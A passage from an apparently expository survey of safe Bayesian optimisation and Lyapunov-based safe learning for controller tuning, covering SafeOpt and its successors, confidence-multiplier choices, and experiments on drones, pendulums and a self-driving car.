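where x is the drone's position, r the target position, v its speed and u the pitch angle that the controller requests. The manufacturer's own on-board controller then carried out the request. Its workings were unknown, so the researchers had no accurate model from which to calculate the best gains.

The two gains, k₁ and k₂, could each range from −0.6 to 0.1, and the search used a grid of 10,000 combinations. The range was chosen to include positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash. The search began at (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but performed poorly, and reducing the gains further would have made the drone unstable. In each flight the target moved by 1 m, and the score penalised position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort over the next five seconds.

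A controller counted as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the initial one. The researchers set the threshold relative to the initial controller's cost, with a margin of 5%. Without a margin, the threshold would equal the initial score, and SafeOpt could not certify any neighbouring setting, so it would never leave its starting point. The researchers reasoned that an unstable drone would score far below the threshold over a long enough flight, so the performance limit would also exclude unstable controllers.

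Berkenkamp and colleagues also removed the Lipschitz constant because they saw it as one more parameter to tune. Their version certifies a setting if the lower end of its GP interval is above the threshold. It tests whether a setting is a potential expander by adding an imaginary measurement equal to the setting's upper bound and checking whether the updated GP would certify anything new. They set the kernel's length scale to 0.05, since they assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 makes a large difference to performance, and the confidence multiplier to 2.

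The algorithm made 30 flights, and none of the settings it tried performed below the threshold. The first three flights tested gains close to the initial ones, which taught it enough to certify a small region as safe. Later flights tested gains further apart and extended this region, and the last ones searched more finely around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage. The initial controller followed the 1 m step poorly, while the final one responded quickly and smoothly. A standard optimiser with the same GP would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the uncertainty was greatest, and the drone would have become unstable on its first flight.

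Thirty flights without a failure are encouraging, but setting β to 2 gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem's. Under the GP, a setting at the edge of the certified region has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If all 30 flights had been at the edge and independent, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%, though most were further inside.

### A crash, and separate safety limits

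A performance threshold did not work for a second controller. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) describes tuning two parameters of a nonlinear control law. The time constant sets how quickly the drone corrects an error, and the damping ratio limits oscillation. This time the score depended only on the position error. Shorter time constants scored better, so the algorithm moved towards them and certified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Then the drone crashed badly and the researchers stopped the experiment.

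The earlier score penalised control effort, so it worsened gradually as the controller became more aggressive. The new score did not. Aggressive settings amplify measurement noise, and at some point the drone loses control and the score drops abruptly. The GP models neighbouring settings as having similar scores, so SafeOpt classified settings beyond that point as safe because of good results just short of it.

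SafeOpt-MC extends SafeOpt by modeling safety separately from performance. It models the performance f and any number of safety functions g₁, g₂ and so on, and each flight provides a measurement of all of them. The algorithm certifies a setting as safe only if every safety function is at least zero there with high confidence. It uses f to identify potential maximizers and the safety functions to identify potential expanders, then tries the setting from either group with the widest confidence interval for any function. SafeOpt's theorem still holds with small changes.

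For the drone, the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, because a high value indicates dangerous oscillation. The safety function was

g(a) = 0.5 − the highest angular velocity during the flight.

Unlike the position error, the angular velocity gives a warning before a crash. A drone that reaches 0.45 rad/s still completes its flight, but it is only 0.05 rad/s below the limit. The margins were always narrow because the manoeuvre is difficult to perform below 0.4 rad/s. With the new limit, the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous settings and tried higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly shorter time constants, and so better performance, within the limit.

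Berkenkamp and colleagues next had the drone fly a circle with a radius of 1 m, allowing a root-mean-square position error of at most 0.2 m. They treated the required speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process, so that flights at one speed also provided information about slightly higher speeds. Starting from the results at 1 m/s, they raised the speed to 1.8 m/s without breaking a limit. The best settings became less aggressive as the speed rose, because a drone that lags behind its target at high speed cannot safely use the settings that work best at low speed.

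These experiments again used the GP's intervals without a Lipschitz constant. The 2021 paper proves that this version is still safe if the intervals are valid, but not that it explores the whole reachable set. The paper also describes the method as suitable mainly for problems with few parameters, because with more parameters the computation grows quickly, as it does for LSE, and a sensible GP prior is harder to choose.

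### Reaching regions that are cut off

SafeOpt treats a flight as a single measurement that nobody can interrupt. In practice, an engineer can monitor the robot's state and switch to another controller when the robot is close to failing. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses such switching to search for safe settings that SafeOpt cannot reach.

GoSafe learns which pairs of a setting and a starting state are safe. It first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. Next it varies the starting state to learn the states from which each known controller can keep the system safe. Finally it tries settings that it has not certified. If the state reaches the border of the region for which GoSafe has a safe controller, GoSafe switches to that controller as a backup policy. A run that ends without a switch adds a new safe setting, from which SafeOpt can explore further.

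The researchers tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole attached to a motor-driven rotating arm, which the controller must keep upright. They tuned two gains. After 20 SafeOpt trials and 100 trials from varied starting states, GoSafe began its wider search. Most runs in this search ended early with a switch to the backup policy, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. In two runs, a common optimiser that discourages failures but does not forbid them found a similar controller after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided these failures but needed more than 100 additional trials, and the gain in performance on this machine was small.

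GoSafe is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if the best controller's path stays among the states for which GoSafe can learn a backup. If the best controller swings the pole through a state from which no known controller can recover it, GoSafe will interrupt the run every time.

Searching over starting states as well as settings quickly becomes impractical. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) write in *GoSafeOpt* that this limits GoSafe to systems with about three state variables or fewer. Their algorithm gets its backup policies from ordinary SafeOpt runs. If a controller completes a safe run, it is also safe from every state along the way, because the future motion depends only on the current state and the controller. Each safe run therefore adds a list of states with a known backup, however many state variables the system has.

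During the wider search, GoSafeOpt reads the state at fixed intervals. The engineer must supply an upper bound on how far the state can move between two readings, and the algorithm switches to a backup if it cannot establish with enough confidence that all states within that distance are safe. This works for limits that apply at every moment, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, but not for limits on a total, such as the energy used in a run. The amounts used before and after the switch can each be within the limit while their sum exceeds it. Sukhija and colleagues used the algorithm on a robot arm with seven joints, a system too complex for GoSafe, and report that it performed considerably better than SafeOpt.

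### Learning more from each trial

SafeOpt's choice of the widest interval can waste trials, because the engineer may learn little about the settings outside the safe set from trying a very uncertain one. GoOSE, a later algorithm, saves trials by checking a setting's safety only when the optimiser proposes it. Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), instead directly measure how much a trial would reveal about the safety of other settings.

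The ISE algorithm considers every pair of a certified setting a and any other setting z. For each pair, it calculates how much a measurement at a would, on average, reduce the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It then tries the a from the pair with the greatest reduction. ISE measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when z has an even chance of being safe and falls to 0 as that chance approaches 0 or 1.

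Suppose that z has an even chance of being safe and that three certified settings all have a standard deviation of 1. SafeOpt would rank them equally if all were potential expanders. The approximate formula in the paper gives these reductions:

| Correlation with z | Standard deviation of the noise | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.08 bits |

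ISE would choose the setting with the high correlation and low noise. It also needs no Lipschitz constant or grid. However, its convergence theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. It guarantees that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it will shrink towards zero, but not that the set will include every point that can be reached safely.

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that first explores and then optimises. On 100 random functions of two variables, ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. A constant that was too high left StageOpt with no potential expanders near the threshold, and one that was too low made it run trials deep inside the safe region. But ISE did only about as well as the GP-based rule from the 2015 quadrotor experiment, which, unlike StageOpt, doesn't use a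 Lipschitz constant, so much of ISE's advantage in this test probably came from dropping the constant. ISE had a clearer lead over both in nine and ten dimensions when some regions were noisier than others, because the other rules don't account for the noise when choosing a trial.

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, treat the problem more generally: an algorithm may measure only in one set, S, but wants to know the function in another set, A. For safe optimisation, S contains the certified settings and A can contain those whose safety is still unknown. One of their rules chooses the measurement that gives the most information about all of A together, whereas ISE considers one target at a time. Another minimises the total variance in A. If f is a draw from a known GP, the variance at any target z after n measurements is at most

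η²(z) + Cγ(n)/√n,

where C is a constant and γ(n) is the most information about A that n measurements in S could provide. For many common kernels, the second term shrinks to zero. The first, η²(z), is the variance that would remain even if the engineer knew f perfectly throughout S. If S contains one setting and its correlation with z is 0.5, then η² is 75% of the prior variance, and no number of repeated trials will reduce it further. The safe set has to grow towards z first. Hübotter and colleagues report that their rules matched or exceeded the best existing methods for safe optimisation.

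*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) applies SafeOpt's principle to systems with unknown, partly random dynamics. The method starts from a set of controls known to be safe, learns the dynamics from the resulting trajectories and uses kernel-based confidence bounds to certify further controls. Unlike SafeOpt and GoSafe, it builds a model of the dynamics, which engineers can also use after training to check whether an untried control is safe.

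## A test of SafeOpt's confidence bounds

SafeOpt's safety theorem relies on a formula for the confidence multiplier β, but engineers who run SafeOpt usually set β to a constant instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their quadrotor, and the GoSafe and GoSafeOpt papers used 3 and 4. In a 2024 study, Fiedler and colleagues, who knew of no implementation that computed β from the formula, tested whether using a constant leads to failures.

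There are practical reasons for the shortcut. The older formulas give intervals so wide that SafeOpt may never leave its initial safe set, and all of them contain the RKHS norm of an unknown function. An engineer can't tune β by starting with a low constant and raising it until the failures stop, because SafeOpt is meant for machines on which no failure is acceptable.

### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

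The first experiment tested the intervals without running SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each. Each data set contained 100 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The GP used the same kernel that had generated the functions, which an engineer would not know in practice. On average, a function left the interval μ(x) ± 2σ(x) at some x in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

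That spread is close to the largest possible. For counts between 0 and 10,000 with a mean of 2,727, the standard deviation cannot exceed 4,453, which it reaches only if every function fails either always or never. A multiplier of 2 therefore works nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. An engineer tuning one machine has one function and does not know which kind it is.

The design of the experiment probably explains much of the spread. The readings came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the readings, the confidence interval for the function's value returns to −2 to 2 whatever the data, because the GP has a prior standard deviation of 1. A function with a norm of 10 can take values up to 10, and if it exceeds 2 in that region, it falls outside the interval in all 10,000 data sets. This isn't necessarily dangerous for a machine,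 because SafeOpt would not certify settings there as safe unless the safety threshold were below −2. The experiment shows that the intervals are invalid, but it does not measure how often SafeOpt fails.

In the second experiment, the researchers set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, and started it from a random safe point with β = 2. On the worst of 100 functions, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (29%). Across all 100 functions, 3.95% of runs had a violation, so most engineers would see few failures. But SafeOpt's theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ for every function that meets its assumptions, and 29% is far above any δ an engineer would choose.

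### A multiplier that engineers can compute

Fiedler and colleagues take a valid multiplier from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis (2013):

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

As in the earlier formulas, B bounds the norm, R is the scale of the noise, and K contains the kernel values between the settings tried so far. The determinant measures how much information these trials have provided, and it grows faster when the settings are farther apart. It replaces the maximum information gain γ, which is harder to compute and gives more conservative bounds.

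In the study's main comparison, the noise never exceeded 0.01, and λ and δ were both 0.01. With B = 10, the multiplier after one trial is 10 + 0.1 × √(4.6 + 9.2), or about 10.4. After 20 trials it is at most about 11, so B still accounts for nearly all of it.

Real-β-SafeOpt is SafeOpt with this multiplier. The table compares it with SafeOpt using a fixed β of 2 and with LoSBO, an algorithm described below. Each row covers 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions whose true norm is 10. Final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

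| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm, Real-β-SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, but almost a third of the runs never started. If the prior standard deviation is 1, a single reading reduces it to about 0.1 at the measured setting, so the interval extends about 1.0 below the mean, compared with 0.2 for β = 2. Real-β-SafeOpt therefore cannot certify any neighbour of a starting point whose score is less than 1.0 above the threshold.

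### Why the norm is hard to bound

The rows for B = 2.5 and B = 20 show how accurately an engineer would need to know the norm. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, although the chosen δ allowed at most 100. With B = 20, twice the true norm, it was safe but did not start in two thirds of the runs.

Engineers can rarely derive such a number from what they know about a system. For many common kernels, the norm is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, in which high frequencies count more. A test driver may know that a small change in a steering gain moves the car by at most 10 cm, but this does not determine the integral. The norm also depends on the kernel. In an example from Wenzel and colleagues, the function sin(2πx) between −1 and 1 has a norm of 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7 under three Matérn kernels,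 which correspond to different assumptions about the function's smoothness. Its Lipschitz constant is 2π, about 6.3, regardless of the kernel.

A norm bound that looks correct can be too low if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

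The estimator that Wenzel and colleagues published in 2026 does not yet solve the problem for SafeOpt. It requires noise-free readings, and it used up to 513 of them for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two, compared with 30 flights in the quadrotor search.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, which takes the norm out of the safety rule. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. After a reading y at setting a, it certifies every setting a′ for which

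y − E − L·d(a, a′) ≥ h.

The same calculation certified starting distances for the car in front of the wall. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, so its guarantee has no failure probability δ. The GP and its multiplier β only determine which certified setting to try next, so a bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, and engineers can adjust β freely while the machine is running.

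LoSBO also performed best in the simulations, mainly because it needs a much smaller margin. Real-β-SafeOpt subtracted about 1.0 from the first reading, whereas LoSBO subtracted 0.02, twice the largest possible error. LoSBO would still be safe with E equal to the largest error, but a safe setting right at the threshold could then produce a reading below it, and the operator might stop the machine unnecessarily.

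However, the comparison favored LoSBO, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. They tested a wrong length scale and a wrong kernel, but not a wrong L. An L that is too low removes LoSBO's guarantee, just as a B that is too low removes SafeOpt's. LoSBO also has no equivalent of SafeOpt's theorem about reaching the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, although they did not encounter such a function.

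LoSBO needs a grid, which limits it to about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by using the shape of the certified set, a union of balls around the settings already tried, each with radius (y − E − h)/L. The algorithm searches every ball for the setting with the highest μ + βσ, starting from several points. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also ran it on test functions with six and ten variables.

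*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path. After a simulated sideways jolt of 1 m, it also had to keep its rate of turn below 0.2 radians per second. It stayed within these limits in both experiments. The first tuned one parameter in 15 trials and improved performance by 70%. The second tuned three parameters in 13 trials and improved performance by a further 28%.

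The Lipschitz constants came from simulation and expert judgement. For the path limit, the researchers used a constant of 4 m over the full range of the single parameter. If E was 0.1 m, as in their simulations, then after a lap on which the car strayed 1 m, the algorithm could certify settings within a distance of (1 − 0.1)/4, or 22.5% of the range. In the second experiment they raised the constant to 10, which reduces this distance to 9%. For the turning limit they used 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the car. Communication faults gave the algorithm some false readings. The car stayed within its limits, but LoSBO's guarantee does not cover such faults, because a reading that is too high by more than E can lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting.

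### Estimating the norm from data

Another remedy keeps the norm in the safety rule but updates its bound after every trial. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that fit the readings and have known norms, then averages those norms and adds a margin because the number of functions is limited. A neural network trained on artificial functions provides a second estimate, but the bound must be at least the average plus the margin. In an example with a true norm of 1, this minimum fell from 5.71 after 5 readings to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

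The guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. This assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few readings and the engineer has allowed the random functions too little variation. The guarantee also covers only the norm estimate, and the 2024 paper does not prove that the whole search is safe.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) supplies that proof and a tighter estimate. The method generates 1,000 random functions, discards just under 80 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm or the neural network's estimate, whichever is higher. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was below the true norm twice. On one function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with B = 1 and did not find the optimum in time with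 B = 25, while the new algorithm found it safely. With the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the function. The engineer no longer guesses a single number but still has to choose how the random functions vary. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernels, so the test does not show how well the method handles a score that drops abruptly.

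Such drops are common near instability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, that distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 if *a* = 0.9999 and grown by about the same factor if *a* = 1.0001. A function with such a drop has a very large norm, even if it is smooth throughout the safe region. Both Tokmak papers therefore also estimate norms for smaller regions around the settings already tried, which allows faster exploration.

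Tokmak and colleagues object that engineers using LoSBO usually do not know the Lipschitz constant L or the noise limit either, and in the 2025 paper they consider estimating L about as difficult as estimating a norm. They are right if the only information is a handful of safe trials. An abrupt drop also makes L very large. In the quadrotor experiment that ended in a crash, an engineer who had estimated L from the good settings would have set it far too low. LoSBO's advantage is that L can also come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, as Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) point out in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, though they add that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. Without a trustworthy simulation, estimating the norm is at least better than guessing it once and never correcting the guess.

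### What successful hardware trials can show

Engineers can defend a fixed multiplier β by using cautious kernel settings, which widen the intervals and can make up for a low β. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that cautious settings (a large prior variance, a large noise variance and short length scales) are usually not hard to find, although the exact settings are. If an engineer makes the prior standard deviation five times larger, for instance, a function's norm relative to the kernel falls from 10 to 2. But choosing the factor of five requires the same knowledge as choosing B.

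The record on real machines is the stronger defence. The quadrotor completed its 30 flights without an unsafe setting, and GoSafe's pendulum never fell. In simulations of the Opel, Menn and colleagues also found no violations in 100 runs of SafeOpt-MC for each number of parameters. There have also been failures, including the quadrotor crash. Menn and colleagues cite a race car on which safe optimisation of a single parameter led to some violations, and other work in which SafeOpt-MC became unsafe when it adjusted its kernel settings during the search.

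Thirty safe flights in one search are much weaker evidence than thirty separate searches, because each flight depends on the earlier ones and all share the same function and kernel. Even on the worst function in the 2024 study, a search with β = 2 had a 71% chance of ending without a violation. At the average violation rate of 3.95%, ten searches would all end without a violation about 67% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an engineer would need 299 independent searches without a failure on the same kind of machine, which is easy in simulation but which nobody does with hardware.

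A violation also does not always mean a crash. In the 30-flight experiment, the threshold was set slightly below the initial controller's performance, so a small false-safe error would have produced a mediocre flight. The record is evidence that engineers can often tune a machine with a fixed multiplier and few serious failures, but it is not enough to state a failure probability for the next machine. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues similarly described SafeOpt in practice as "cautious" and not as a method that enforces hard limits.

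For control engineers, the 2025 paper reaches the stricter conclusion that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt and related algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If a crash only ends a trial and doesn't damage the robot, Fiedler and colleagues recommend algorithms that accept a few crashes, because bolder exploration can find better controllers.

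## Learning a pendulum's region of attraction while staying inside it

SafeOpt's certificates hold only for runs that begin in one starting state, so they don't show which other states a controller can recover from. Those states make up the controller's *region of attraction*, from which it brings the system back to its resting point. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) estimates this region with experiments that stay inside it. The method combines a GP with a Lyapunov function, the standard tool in control theory for proving that a system settles.

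### Lyapunov functions and their sublevel sets

A Lyapunov function V works like the height of a marble in a bowl. It is zero at the resting point, which engineers place at the origin, and positive at every other state, and it falls as the system moves. If the state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x), then V changes at the rate

V̇(x) = ∂V/∂x · f(x).

An engineer can calculate this from the state x alone, without simulating a run.

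The sublevel set for a level c contains all states with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose that this set is bounded and that V̇ is negative everywhere in it except at the origin. V then decreases on the boundary, where V = c, so the system cannot leave the set, which makes the set forward invariant. For any level a between zero and c, V falls faster than some fixed positive rate while it is between a and c, so it drops below a within a finite time. Because a can be arbitrarily close to zero, the system approaches the origin, and the sublevel set lies in the region of attraction. If the set also contains no failure states, it is a safe set for this controller.

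For the one-variable system ẋ = −x + x³, the function V = x² has derivative V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0. Each set x² ≤ c with c < 1 is therefore in the region of attraction. The system stays at ±1 if it starts there and diverges if it starts farther out, so the true region is the open interval from −1 to 1.

A decrease in V at one state doesn't prove that the state is in the region of attraction, because the system may move on to a state where V rises. V must also fall at every other state where its value is the same or lower. Since the sublevel sets are nested, the estimate is the set with the largest c for which V falls at every state inside. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives the example of a controller that levitates an iron ball. The states where V fell covered more space than any sublevel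 set within the target domain. The paper interprets this as a sign that the true region is larger than the certified one, but the extra states have no guarantee.

### A Gaussian process for the rate of change

In practice the engineer knows the system only approximately. Berkenkamp and colleagues write it as ẋ = f(x) + g(x), where f is the engineer's model of the system under a fixed controller and g is the model's unknown error. In the example, the model might be f(x) = −x and the error g(x) = x³. An engineer who trusted the model alone would compute V̇ = −2x², which is negative at every state except the origin, and would consider the controller safe everywhere.

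Each experiment measures how fast the state is changing at some x. Subtracting f(x) leaves a noisy reading of g(x), and a GP fitted to these readings has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Because V̇ depends linearly on g, it is a GP too, with

mean ∂V/∂x · (μ(x) + f(x)) and standard deviation |∂V/∂x| σ(x).

Suppose that at x = 0.5 the GP predicts an error of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then V̇ has a mean of 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5 + 0.1) = −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With β = 2, the interval runs from −0.5 to −0.3, so V falls. At x = 0.8, further from the data, the GP might predict an error of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The interval for V̇ then runs from −1.44 to 0.16, and V might be rising. Until more data narrow this interval, c must stay below 0.8², or 0.64.

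A computer can check only a finite number of states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use a grid with spacing τ. At every grid point in the sublevel set, they require the upper end of the interval to lie below −Lτ, where L is a Lipschitz constant for V̇. This ensures that V̇ is also negative between the grid points. (In one dimension half this margin would be enough, since no state is more than τ/2 from a grid point.) In the example, V̇ changes at a rate of at most 4 between −1 and 1, so L = 5 is a cautious choice, and τ = 0.002 gives a margin of 0.01. With τ = 0.1, the margin would be 0.5, and the algorithm could certify nothing, however much data it had, because V̇ never goes below −0.5 in this example.

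L follows from bounds on f, g and V, and the bound on g comes from its RKHS norm. β also depends on this norm, so an engineer who underestimates it makes both safeguards too weak.

The margin also makes the check fail near the origin. V̇ is zero at the origin, and in the example it is above −0.01 for every x within about 0.07 of the origin. The check therefore has to leave out an initial safe set around the origin, which the engineer must already know to be in the region of attraction.

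The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It finds the largest c for which every grid point in the sublevel set passes the check.
2. It drives the system to the state in this set where σ(x) is greatest.
3. It measures the rate of change there and updates the GP.

The system can use any exploration method to get to the chosen state, provided that the original controller takes over at the boundary of the set. That controller is therefore its own backup policy. If the algorithm uses the multiplier from SafeOpt's 2015 theorem, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all the sets it produces lie together in the true region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove a counterpart of SafeOpt's exploration theorem for a variant that uses L to expand the set. Both results assume that the system can reach any state in the set, which is not always true of a real machine.

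### The first pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The state consisted of the angle and angular velocity. The pendulum had a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, and the motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back from beyond 30°.

The engineer's model treated the pendulum as linear, ignored friction and set the mass 0.05 kg too low. The mass error alone has a large effect, because a torque that just balances a 0.15 kg pendulum at 30° would balance a 0.10 kg one at about 49°. The researchers used this model to design a standard linear controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function. They set β to 2 and τ to 0.002. The initial safe set contained angles up to 5° and angular velocities up to 10° per second.

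The sublevel set calculated from the model alone was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned set was larger than the initial safe set and lay inside the true one. It did not fill the true set, partly because of the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce.

### Changing the controller as well

The 2016 algorithm learns where a fixed controller is safe but does not improve the controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extends it to a policy that changes during learning. Here the GP models the next state as a function of both the current state x and the action u. Measurements of an action's effect in a given state remain valid when the policy changes, unlike measurements of a particular controller.

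Time now advances in steps, so V has to be lower after each step than before it. The GP gives an interval for the next state, and the Lipschitz constant of V turns this into an upper bound on the next value of V. The algorithm compares this bound with two limits. Suppose that V is 0.30 at the current state, that the certified level c is 0.80 and that the grid margin is 0.01:

| Action | Upper bound on V after the step | Can be part of the policy | Can be tried once |
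|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.60 | no | yes |
| C | 0.90 | no | no |

Action A certainly lowers V by more than the margin. If a policy chooses such an action at every grid point in a sublevel set, that set is part of the policy's region of attraction. Action B may raise V, but the next state will still be in the certified set, and the current policy can bring the system back from there, so the algorithm is allowed to try B to learn its effect. Action C might take the system out of the set.

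Ideally, each update would find the policy with the largest certifiable sublevel set, but that problem is intractable. The practical algorithm instead uses gradient descent on the policy to minimise the expected long-term cost plus a penalty based on the upper bound for V. It then fixes the policy and computes the largest c that passes the check. The penalty does not guarantee that the policy meets the condition everywhere, but the check finds the states where it fails. If an update makes the certified set smaller, the engineer can return to the earlier policy, whose certificate is still valid.

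A policy that reacts more sharply needs a finer grid. The Lipschitz constant in the margin is L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_V, where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. If L_V and L_f are both 1, raising L_π from 1 to 10 raises the constant in the margin from 3 to 12. To keep the same margin, the grid spacing must shrink to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many points in two dimensions.

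Theorem 4 describes an idealised version of the algorithm that can solve the policy problem exactly. It assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of the model error, known Lipschitz constants, a given Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe near the origin. With probability at least 1 − δ, three statements then hold together:

- The certified set is always in the true region of attraction of the current policy.
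- No action that the algorithm tries takes the system out of that region.
- After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has certified at least the state-action pairs that it could have reached by knowing the next value of V to within ε, and never more than perfect knowledge would allow.

The third statement does not apply to the practical algorithm, which keeps the safety checks but is not guaranteed to grow its certified set as far as possible.

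The experiment again used a simulated pendulum and a model that underestimated its mass and left out friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The researchers used the policy's long-term cost as V, which falls along the motion if every state other than the origin has a positive cost. The initial policy was optimal for the wrong model, so it pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the policy performed much better. The pendulum never fell during learning.

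In this run, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than jointly at all states. Their theorem's safety guarantee therefore does not cover the experiment. In a later test by Fiedler and colleagues, a multiplier of 2 failed often on some of the functions. A wrong label is most dangerous near the boundary of the set, where a single step with rising V can take the system outside.

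### The cost of the grid and the shape of the set

As with LSE, the grid limits the method to systems with few variables. A grid with 200 points per axis has 40,000 points in two dimensions and 6.4 × 10¹³ in six. At a million points per second, a computer would need two years to check the six-dimensional grid for one policy. Six dimensions also require a finer grid, because Berkenkamp and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest grid point by adding up the distances along each axis. At equal spacing, the greatest such distance is three times as large in six dimensions as in two, so the same margin requires 600 points per axis, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ in total. They suggest using a fine grid only where necessary, and point out that the check need not run in real time.

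The shape of V also limits the estimate, and more computing power would not change that. V is quadratic, so its sublevel sets are ellipses. If the true region of attraction were a square, the largest ellipse inside it would cover 79% of its area. In a six-dimensional cube, the largest ellipsoid would cover 8% of the volume. The states left out may be safe, but any c large enough to include them would also include unsafe states.

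Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, therefore learn the shape of the Lyapunov function. They define it as V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network built to output zero only at the origin. This makes V zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights are. Training only has to make V decrease along the system's trajectories over as large a set of states as possible.

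Richards and colleagues treat this as a classification problem. They first certify a sublevel set on a grid, as in the 2017 algorithm, then sample states just outside it and simulate the controller from each one. If a simulated run ends in the certified set, its starting state must be safe too, because the controller can stabilize the pendulum from there. They train the network to put these safe states inside the sublevel set and the others outside, with a heavy penalty wherever V rises at a safe state. They then certify the new set and repeat the process.

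They compared the result with a quadratic Lyapunov function and a sixth-degree polynomial one for the same linear controller on a simulated pendulum. They found the sixth-degree polynomial by *sum-of-squares* programming, which efficiently searches for a suitable polynomial when the dynamics are also polynomial. The neural network's set covered most of the true region and more than either alternative. The sixth-degree polynomial did badly because sum-of-squares programming could not take the motor's torque limit into account.

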